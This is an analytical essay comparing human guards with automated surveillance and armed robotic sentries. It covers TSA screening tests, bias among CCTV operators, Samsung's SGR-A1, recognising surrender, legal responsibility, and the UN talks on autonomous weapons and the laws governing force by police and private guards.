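DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), the public summary of the audit, describes a combined test of body scanners, the software that marks anything unusual on an outline of the passenger, and the screeners who investigate the marks. The result therefore doesn't prove that people are hopeless at this work. Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, but didn't say publicly how many failures each caused. In the case of the taped bomb, a machine raised the alarm and a person got it wrong. In other cases the scanner may have shown the screener nothing. The tests are evidence against a system in which machines detect and people decide, at least as the TSA ran it.

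Later tests went somewhat better, but the TSA still failed more than half the time, according to Kerley and Cook (2017), *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that an audit issued in November 2025 again raised serious concerns, including whether the scanners can find threats in shoes now that passengers may keep them on. If they can't, the problem comes from a rule change that the equipment couldn't support.

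The TSA also employed officers to judge passengers by their behaviour. The programme had more than 2,800 staff and cost about $878 million between 2007 and 2012. Roth doubted that it worked, citing government auditors who reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that its indicators of dangerous passengers might be ineffective.

He also gave two cases where an official's hunch was right. In 1999 a customs officer in Port Angeles, Washington, thought Ahmed Ressam was acting "hinky" and had his car searched, which revealed explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned away Mohammed al Qahtani, the intended twentieth hijacker of 11 September, because his answers were evasive. But nobody has counted the innocent travellers whom other officers found suspicious, or the dangerous ones who seemed normal. Both officials also dealt with the suspect face to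 face, which somebody watching a silent camera cannot do.

### Whom British camera operators watched

The closest study of people doing the watching part of a guard's job is Norris and Armstrong's *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*. Between May 1995 and April 1996, they spent 592 hours shadowing 25 operators in three British control rooms. A system with 20 cameras produced about 43 million frames a day, so the operators had to ignore nearly everything. The researchers recorded 888 occasions when an operator watched somebody for more than a minute or responded to a request from outside.

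In 30% of these cases the reason was crime, and in 22% it was disorder. The largest group, 36%, were cases with no obvious reason, where the person was doing nothing suspicious and was not a known offender. Men made up 93% of the people watched, teenagers 39% and black people 31%. Norris and Armstrong estimate that operators picked out black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would suggest.

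Those figures alone don't prove prejudice, because some groups might have behaved more suspiciously than others. The reasons for watching them are more telling:

| Person watched | Share watched for no obvious reason |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

(These shares average more than 36%, apparently because they leave out the cases in which the researchers could not identify a person.)

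The arrest figures support the same conclusion. Black people made up 32% of those watched but only 9% of those arrested, so watching a black person led to an arrest about a fifth as often as watching anybody else. Arrests depend on the police as well as on the person's conduct, but if the police shared the operators' attitudes, that should have raised the black share of arrests.

The operators used context, but often badly. One became suspicious of a man crossing a car park with a woman at three in the morning because he had his hood up and it wasn't raining, although it was bitterly cold. Another watched a black man with dreadlocks fiddling with a bicycle until he fitted a lamp to it and rode away. Two operators decided that a young black man with a bag had just exchanged drugs in a handshake. They followed him to a clothes shop and waited for him to run out with stolen goods, then zoomed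 in and saw that he worked there, which a guard who passed the shop every day might have known.

Operators also believed they could recognise a petty criminal by his walk, but the signs they gave included two opposite ones, a raised head and a lowered head.

The cameras gave women very little protection. In nearly 600 hours, operators watched only one woman for her own safety, as she went to a cash machine and back. They watched women out of sexual interest five times as often. One night an operator saw a couple arguing beside a car and invited police officers to watch. The man hit the woman hard enough to make her stumble, and nobody sent help. The incident lasted 25 minutes, and by the end six men were cheering and booing at the screen.

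This case counts against the view that guarding mainly needs human understanding. The men knew exactly what they were looking at, which a detector would not. The woman in the car park would need an operator who understood her situation and cared about it.

### People and a program on the same clips

In *Is it interesting?* (2004), Hannah Dee and David Hogg of the University of Leeds compared people directly with software. They asked 12 students to imagine that they were security guards and rate the behaviour of 23 people, most of them actors, in clips from a building's foyer. The students broadly agreed with one another. All 66 correlations between pairs of raters were positive, and 62 were statistically significant.

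The students disagreed sharply about a few clips. In one, a man sits on the floor for a while and then leaves. Some students gave this clip the lowest possible score, which is worrying because people who judge this way might overlook a man who has collapsed. In two other clips, some students thought they saw one person pass a package to another.

The program they were comparing with the students used only a person's path. The researchers marked the exits and obstacles by hand, and the program counted the frames in which somebody's movement did not fit a route to each exit. Its score was

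S = (inconsistent frames for the best-fitting exit) ÷ (all frames).

Scoring people by their path gives a high score to someone who wanders about and a low score to someone who walks straight out. An earlier outdoor test showed the weakness of this approach, because several people rated an ambulance as highly interesting although its path was dull.

The program is now far out of date, since a vision-language model can recognise an ambulance. Even with a newer model, the design could measure only how closely a program agrees with people, not where people are wrong, because it treats the students' median rating as the right answer. The street scenes used by Troscianko and colleagues would allow a fairer comparison between people and programs, because the researchers knew which scenes had ended in crime.

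### How far the evidence applies to private guards

Some of this evidence concerns private security staff. Private firms supplied the operators in two of the three British control rooms, and some airports in the 2015 tests had private screeners. Roth said the results were consistent across every airport, so private employment alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

The control-room findings are about thirty years old, and attitudes, training and the law have changed since. They show what operators with wide discretion and little supervision did then, not how often guards discriminate today. The attention research depends less on when it was done, but it measures whether people notice something, which is only the first part of a guard's job.

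All of this evidence applies better to a security robot's remote operator than to a guard on foot. Norris and Armstrong call the camera operator "both deaf and dumb" because he can't hear people or question them. A guard on foot can ask a man with a bicycle whether it's his. An operator who speaks through a robot can do the same, provided that he asks before giving orders.

None of these studies measures how often guards use force wrongly. The survey of troops in Iraq covered violence, but soldiers in combat face much more fear and anger than a hospital guard does. Error rates from checkpoints or control rooms are also a poor guide to how guards use force, because someone who is bad at spotting threats can still be restrained in dealing with them.

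### Errors a machine would avoid or copy

A rule-following machine would avoid errors caused by fatigue, boredom or spite. Its threshold for raising an alarm doesn't rise by itself because the last thousand people were harmless, and it would not have followed women for pleasure. But a manager could still reproduce the screener's drift towards "nothing there" by raising the confidence threshold after a month of false alarms, and the change would affect every camera at once.

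A rule-following robot would copy any prejudice in its instructions. In the poorest of the three British areas, the police officer who set up the scheme told operators that black youths were the priority target. The operators concentrated on a junction with a row of bus stops, where black teenagers gathered after school. A site could produce much the same result today by drawing a loitering zone around the bus stops and switching it on when school ends. The rule would not mention race, and the robot, unlike a human operator, could not ignore it. If the zone were published, a parent could at least object to it, which is harder to do with an operator's private opinion about clothing such as hats.

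A trained model could pick up the same prejudices. If a vendor used the operators' choices as labels for "suspicious", the model would learn to flag baseball caps, hoods and black teenagers. Arrests would make better labels because they would show that most of those teenagers had done nothing, but they would miss whatever the operators and police chose to ignore. Nobody went to help the woman who was hit beside the car, so a model trained on arrests would learn to classify that recording as harmless.

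## Armed sentries and the decision to use force

There is usually time to correct an unarmed security robot's mistakes. If it wrongly warns the nurse over its loudspeaker, the hospital can apologise in the morning, and an operator who notices the collapsed man ten minutes late can still send an ambulance. A wrongful shooting can't be undone, so the choice between following rules and judging the situation matters more when the robot is armed.

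### South Korea's SGR-A1

The best-known armed sentry is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin built to guard the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Development began in 2006, and South Korea reportedly first tested it in the zone in 2010. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, describes how it handles an intruder:

1. Three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software look for people. They can find one up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night.
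2. The sentry gives a spoken warning.
3. The software looks for signs of surrender, such as the intruder dropping his weapon and raising his hands.
4. If he does not surrender, the sentry can fire a light machine gun at him from up to 800 metres away.

Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Like the car-park rule, this treats presence in a closed place as a sign of bad intent. Velez-Green defends it by arguing that anyone who gets within range is probably a combatant, because there are no civilians in the zone and most North Korean refugees have to travel through China. He accepts that the sensors cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, and says that a weapon like this would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border.

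His argument for fixed rules is reasonable. A machine doesn't need to understand people if the army can keep out everyone it might misunderstand. But his argument covers only "most" refugees. A North Korean soldier who walks south to defect looks just like one who walks south to attack, so the defector's life depends on whether the software recognises his surrender.

### Can it fire without approval?

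In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told an engineering institute that a human, not the robot, should make the ultimate decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make it. He also cites Arkin, several news organisations and a university report for the US Navy's research office, all of which describe an autonomous mode. Samsung denied that the robot had one. Popular Science reported in 2007 that the company insisted a person must engage a key before the robot fires, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

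None of this evidence is strong. An engineer might use the word "should" about either design, and the later reports may repeat the earlier ones. The denials are weak too, because South Korea had already received bad press about killer robots on its border and, as Velez-Green points out, neither it nor Samsung could have admitted to an autonomous mode. Both accounts could be true if they describe different versions or settings.

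Velez-Green prefers a sentry that fires unless a human stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". He argues that several groups of attackers could cross at once, and an operator who had to approve every shot could not keep up. A sniper might escape in the moment it takes to get permission. The demilitarised zone is about 250 kilometres long and Seoul is only 35 miles away, so a faster defence would also make an attack less tempting and war less likely.

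The operator can stop such a sentry with a signal or a switch on the machine. Velez-Green concedes that this probably would not save the first person it shot by mistake, only later ones. His point about overload also counts against his own proposal, since an operator facing too many intruders to approve each shot would also be unable to veto each one.

A sentry usually has plenty of time to ask a person before firing on a lone intruder. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second who is first detected two miles away takes about 29 minutes to come within the gun's range. At night, when the sentry first detects people at one mile, the approach takes about 10 minutes. Hills and trees would shorten both times. By comparison, the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about one minute to decide.

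Other armies have also accepted the delay of waiting for a human command. DoDAAM, another South Korean company, makes a larger gun turret called the Super aEgis II. Simon Parkin visited the company for the BBC and reported in *Killer robots* (2015) that an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a further command to fire. An engineer told him that the original version could fire by itself, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. This is the manufacturer's own account, but a company has little reason to invent customers' doubts about its product, and these were military buyers with no obvious objection to automation.

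### Recognising surrender

Robert Sparrow asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether it would be ethical to deploy autonomous weapons that could not reliably recognise surrender. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Surrender therefore requires one person to communicate that he intends to stop fighting, and whoever is aiming at him to understand.

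A soldier may surrender by raising his hands, waving something white, kneeling or shouting, and a badly wounded one may be unable to do any of these. A machine that misses or misreads the signs may kill someone the law protects. The same movements can also mean something else, because people raise their arms to climb a fence or to shield their eyes from a searchlight. An attacker can also fake a surrender to get closer. The protocol forbids this as perfidy, but a sentry still has to allow for it.

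If the SGR-A1 required an intruder both to drop a weapon and to raise his hands, an unarmed defector could not pass the test. Velez-Green gives those movements only as an example, so the actual test may be broader. He reports no error rate for it.

A hypothetical example shows how faking makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 people approach the sentry, of whom 90 are attackers and 10 want to surrender. The software recognises 95% of genuine surrenders, and 5% of attackers fake one. On average the sentry holds fire for 9.5 people who mean it and 4.5 who don't, and shoots at one genuine surrenderer in every 200 arrivals. Attackers then learn that raised hands stop the gun, and half of them start doing it. The sentry now holds fire for 45 attackers, so only 17% of the people with raised hands mean it:

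9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 45) = 17%.

The army will be tempted to tighten the test for surrender. If the stricter test recognises only 70% of genuine surrenders, the sentry will shoot at three in every ten people who are trying to give up.

One reply to Sparrow is that armies already use weapons that cannot accept a surrender. A missile in flight will hit a man whether or not he raises his hands. Sparrow accepts this when little time passes between launch and impact, since the target has almost no opportunity to surrender. He objects to weapons that operate for long periods, and a border sentry may stand in the same place for years.

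Another reply is that the sentry can tell people how to surrender. It could order them over a loudspeaker to put down anything they are carrying, lie face down and wait. A machine can recognise one fixed posture more easily than every possible sign of surrender, and the order is fair to somebody who hears it, understands it and can obey. But it doesn't protect someone who is deaf, or who panics and runs. It also requires people to surrender in a form the machine recognises, while the law requires only that they make their intention clear.

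The most persuasive reply for a sentry is Arkin's point that a robot has no need to protect itself. The machine can keep its gun aimed at someone with raised hands until a person arrives, and if the surrender is false, the army might lose only a turret. That would remove much of the pressure to make the test for surrender stricter. The argument would be weaker if the sentry was protecting soldiers asleep behind it, and it would not help someone whose surrender the software had failed to notice.

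Soldiers misread surrenders too, especially at night and when they are frightened. If a robot sentry made fewer such mistakes, Sparrow's argument from error would favour the robot. Testing whether it does would require showing both the same genuine, ambiguous and faked surrenders.

### Who answers for a wrongful shooting

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known argument about responsibility for killings by autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills someone it should have spared, Sparrow argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes and cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to fight a war with weapons if nobody can fairly be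 held responsible for the deaths they cause.

Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to a sentry like the SGR-A1. If it shot a defector because its engineers had programmed it to treat every human as an enemy, the rule would have worked as intended, and investigators could find out who had approved it and who had decided that the zone was empty enough to use it. The argument is stronger when applied to a model that had learned from examples to recognise hostile behaviour, because nobody would have written the rule it applied. A machine whose judgement is closer to a guard's therefore makes it harder to assign blame for its mistakes.

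A common reply is that governments can simply decide who is responsible. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it sometimes kills the wrong people accepts that risk, as he does when he orders an artillery barrage. Civil law often works this way. An employer, for example, can owe compensation for an accident he did not cause himself. But criminal punishment usually requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and a commander who had good reason to trust the sentry might have none of these. The state could then compensate the victim's family without anyone going to prison.

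Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a better decision. An operator who has only a second or two to stop a sentry from firing could still take the blame for the shot, much as the Patriot tactical director did after the F-18 shootdown.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

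This does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. American officials have explained at the United Nations that no single level of judgement is appropriate for every weapon, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use one. On that reading, an officer might exercise enough judgement by deciding to switch on a sentry in an empty border zone.

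The directive does treat the choice of human targets as a special case. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, but only if they select objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. An American version of the SGR-A1 that chose by itself which people to shoot would therefore need the review, while one that waited for an operator to approve each target generally would not.

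### The draft rules and the agreed text

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch.

The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. It also sets out what this involves:

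- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

A border sentry would easily meet some of these conditions because it stays in one place, has a known range and can have an off switch. The last condition is harder to meet because the SGR-A1 targets people.

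In September 2026 the group debated its chairman's suggestion to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel supported the change because the original phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon continuously. Singapore objected to another proposal, under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout an operation, citing air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. These objections have some merit, but they would not apply to a man who takes ten minutes to walk across a border zone.

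The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, did not ask for continuous control either. It told the meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but need not directly control the weapon itself. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the limits on target, time and area should be compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, while the Red Cross wanted all of them to apply in every case, though the details could vary.

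The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch considers it significantly watered down, and blames Russia and the United States among others. The main changes were:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the laws of war | Only the law that applies in armed conflict |
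| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered along with use | References removed |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Paragraph deleted from the draft of 3 September |

The chairman explained the last deletion to the delegates on 3 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken their existing obligations. A week later, France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the missing points that needed more work, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

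The adopted text also omits requirements for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These requirements were not in the December draft, but they appeared in a later version that the group discussed in 2026 and were removed before adoption. The chairman had acknowledged that some states did not regard them as agreed legal terms. A United Nations transcript shows that another delegation wanted to qualify them, so that a weapon would only have to be predictable enough to inform human judgement.

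It is hard to build a sentry that is both predictable and good at judging situations. A commander can easily predict the behaviour of a sentry that fires at anyone who does not raise his hands, but it may kill a defector. A sentry that uses a vision-language model might recognise the defector, but the commander could not list in advance the cases in which it would fire. The law requires the commander both to anticipate a weapon's effects and to spare people who are surrendering, and a sentry that makes one of these duties easier to meet may make the other harder.

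The definition of an autonomous weapon also matters for the SGR-A1. Shortly before the adoption, the chairman said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, limiting a system to a class of targets does not exclude it from the definition if the system itself selects which targets in that class to attack. "Any human in the zone" looks like such a class. So if the SGR-A1 has an autonomous mode, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon even if South Korea always had an operator approve its shots.

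### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules that could ban or limit such weapons. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, without committing to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The instrument could still become a binding treaty, because the experts can recommend its legal form.

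The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it had seen no convincing case for extra restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The US delegation said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. Both countries prefer national guidelines to an international treaty, and the United States also wanted flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

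Existing law already prohibits shooting somebody who is surrendering, whether a soldier or a robotic sentry does it. But it does not specify how reliably a machine must recognise raised hands before an army may rely on it. A treaty could require a test, although nobody has proposed a pass mark. If each country sets its own, the risk of a sentry shooting a surrendering defector will vary from one border to another.

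The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Under those rules, most armed sentries could still detect, warn and aim, but a person would have to decide to shoot. The organisation argues that autonomous weapons can have unpredictable effects and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. Anews reports that, after the conference, the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

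Under a ban on targeting people, no one would need to measure how well machines recognise surrender, because no machine would act on that judgement. The drawback Velez-Green describes is that a sentry that waits for approval could be too slow against many attackers at once. The ban would also rule out a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Anyone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should therefore want to see how machines' mistakes compare with soldiers' before supporting the ban, though the comparison is unnecessary for those who think a machine should never choose to kill a person.

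### Police and private guards

The United Nations talks cover armed conflict. An armed robot in a hospital car park would fall under different, generally stricter laws. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy, but a police officer needs a reason to shoot a particular person at a particular moment.

International human rights law protects the right to life, and the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. In the United States, police must also obey the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that an officer may not shoot a fleeing suspect without probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The Fourth Amendment generally does not bind private guards. They work under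 state laws on self-defence, assault, arrest and licensing, and people they injure can sue them and their employers.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a group campaigning to ban autonomous weapons, examined police robots in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016). He accepted that a designer might get a robot to recognise raised hands, but thought the legal standards for using force would be much harder to build in. An officer has to decide whether someone is about to hurt somebody, how badly, and whether anything less than shooting would prevent it. A man who reaches into his jacket at a traffic stop may be getting his licence or a gun. Officers can misjudge this too, and some have killed people who were reaching for a wallet. But a robot that applied a rule to the movement alone would respond the same way in both cases, so it would either shoot people who were getting their licence or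 wait while others drew a gun.

A guard robot has no life of its own to defend, so it could wait before using force. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, considered private security robots in *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017), and one question is whether such a robot may use deadly force at all. Much of the law on force assumes that the person using it is frightened. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson explain in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) that under American self-defence law, the person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and must respond in proportion. They point out that a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself.

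They describe each case of self-defence by the threat, the protector and the person or thing protected. This makes it easier to see what a robot could claim:

| Who or what needs protection | Could deadly force by a robot be justified? |
|---|---|
| The robot | No, because it is only property |
| Parked cars | Generally no, because a human guard may not kill merely to protect property |
| A person facing death or serious injury | Possibly, because a human guard could use force to defend her |

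Zhu and colleagues study the reverse case, in which somebody damages a robot out of fear. In one example, a robot quietly follows a tired person walking home at night and then speeds up to pass. The person could reasonably feel threatened and hit it. Because the robot is only property, even a fairly small threat can justify destroying it. The woman in hiding might therefore be within her rights to smash a security robot that rolled towards her in the dark. If the robot were armed and had a rule to protect itself, it would injure her to prevent damage to property.

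American courts have already dealt with a very simple armed sentry. In 1967 an Iowa couple, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened the bedroom door. It hit Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to take old bottles and jars. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971) the state's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 against the couple, reasoning that an owner could not use a mechanical device to inflict force that he would have had no right to inflict in person.

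The shotgun worked as set, but its rule was over-inclusive, like the car-park rule, because it would also have fired at a child or a firefighter. The case also shows that responsibility can be easy to assign when the machine is simple. The couple had set the gun, so they paid damages, although neither of them was in the house. If a hospital bought an armed robot that learned whom to shoot, someone it shot could sue the hospital, the security company and the manufacturer, and each could blame another.

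That ruling leaves only the defence of people. Suppose the man finds the woman behind the car and attacks her with a knife. A human guard could lawfully shoot him if nothing else would save her, so the rule about mechanical devices would not by itself forbid a robot to do the same. But the robot would have to tell the attacker from the victim while they struggled, and she might have taken the knife from him. A siren, a floodlight and a call to the police could help her without requiring the robot to choose whom to shoot.
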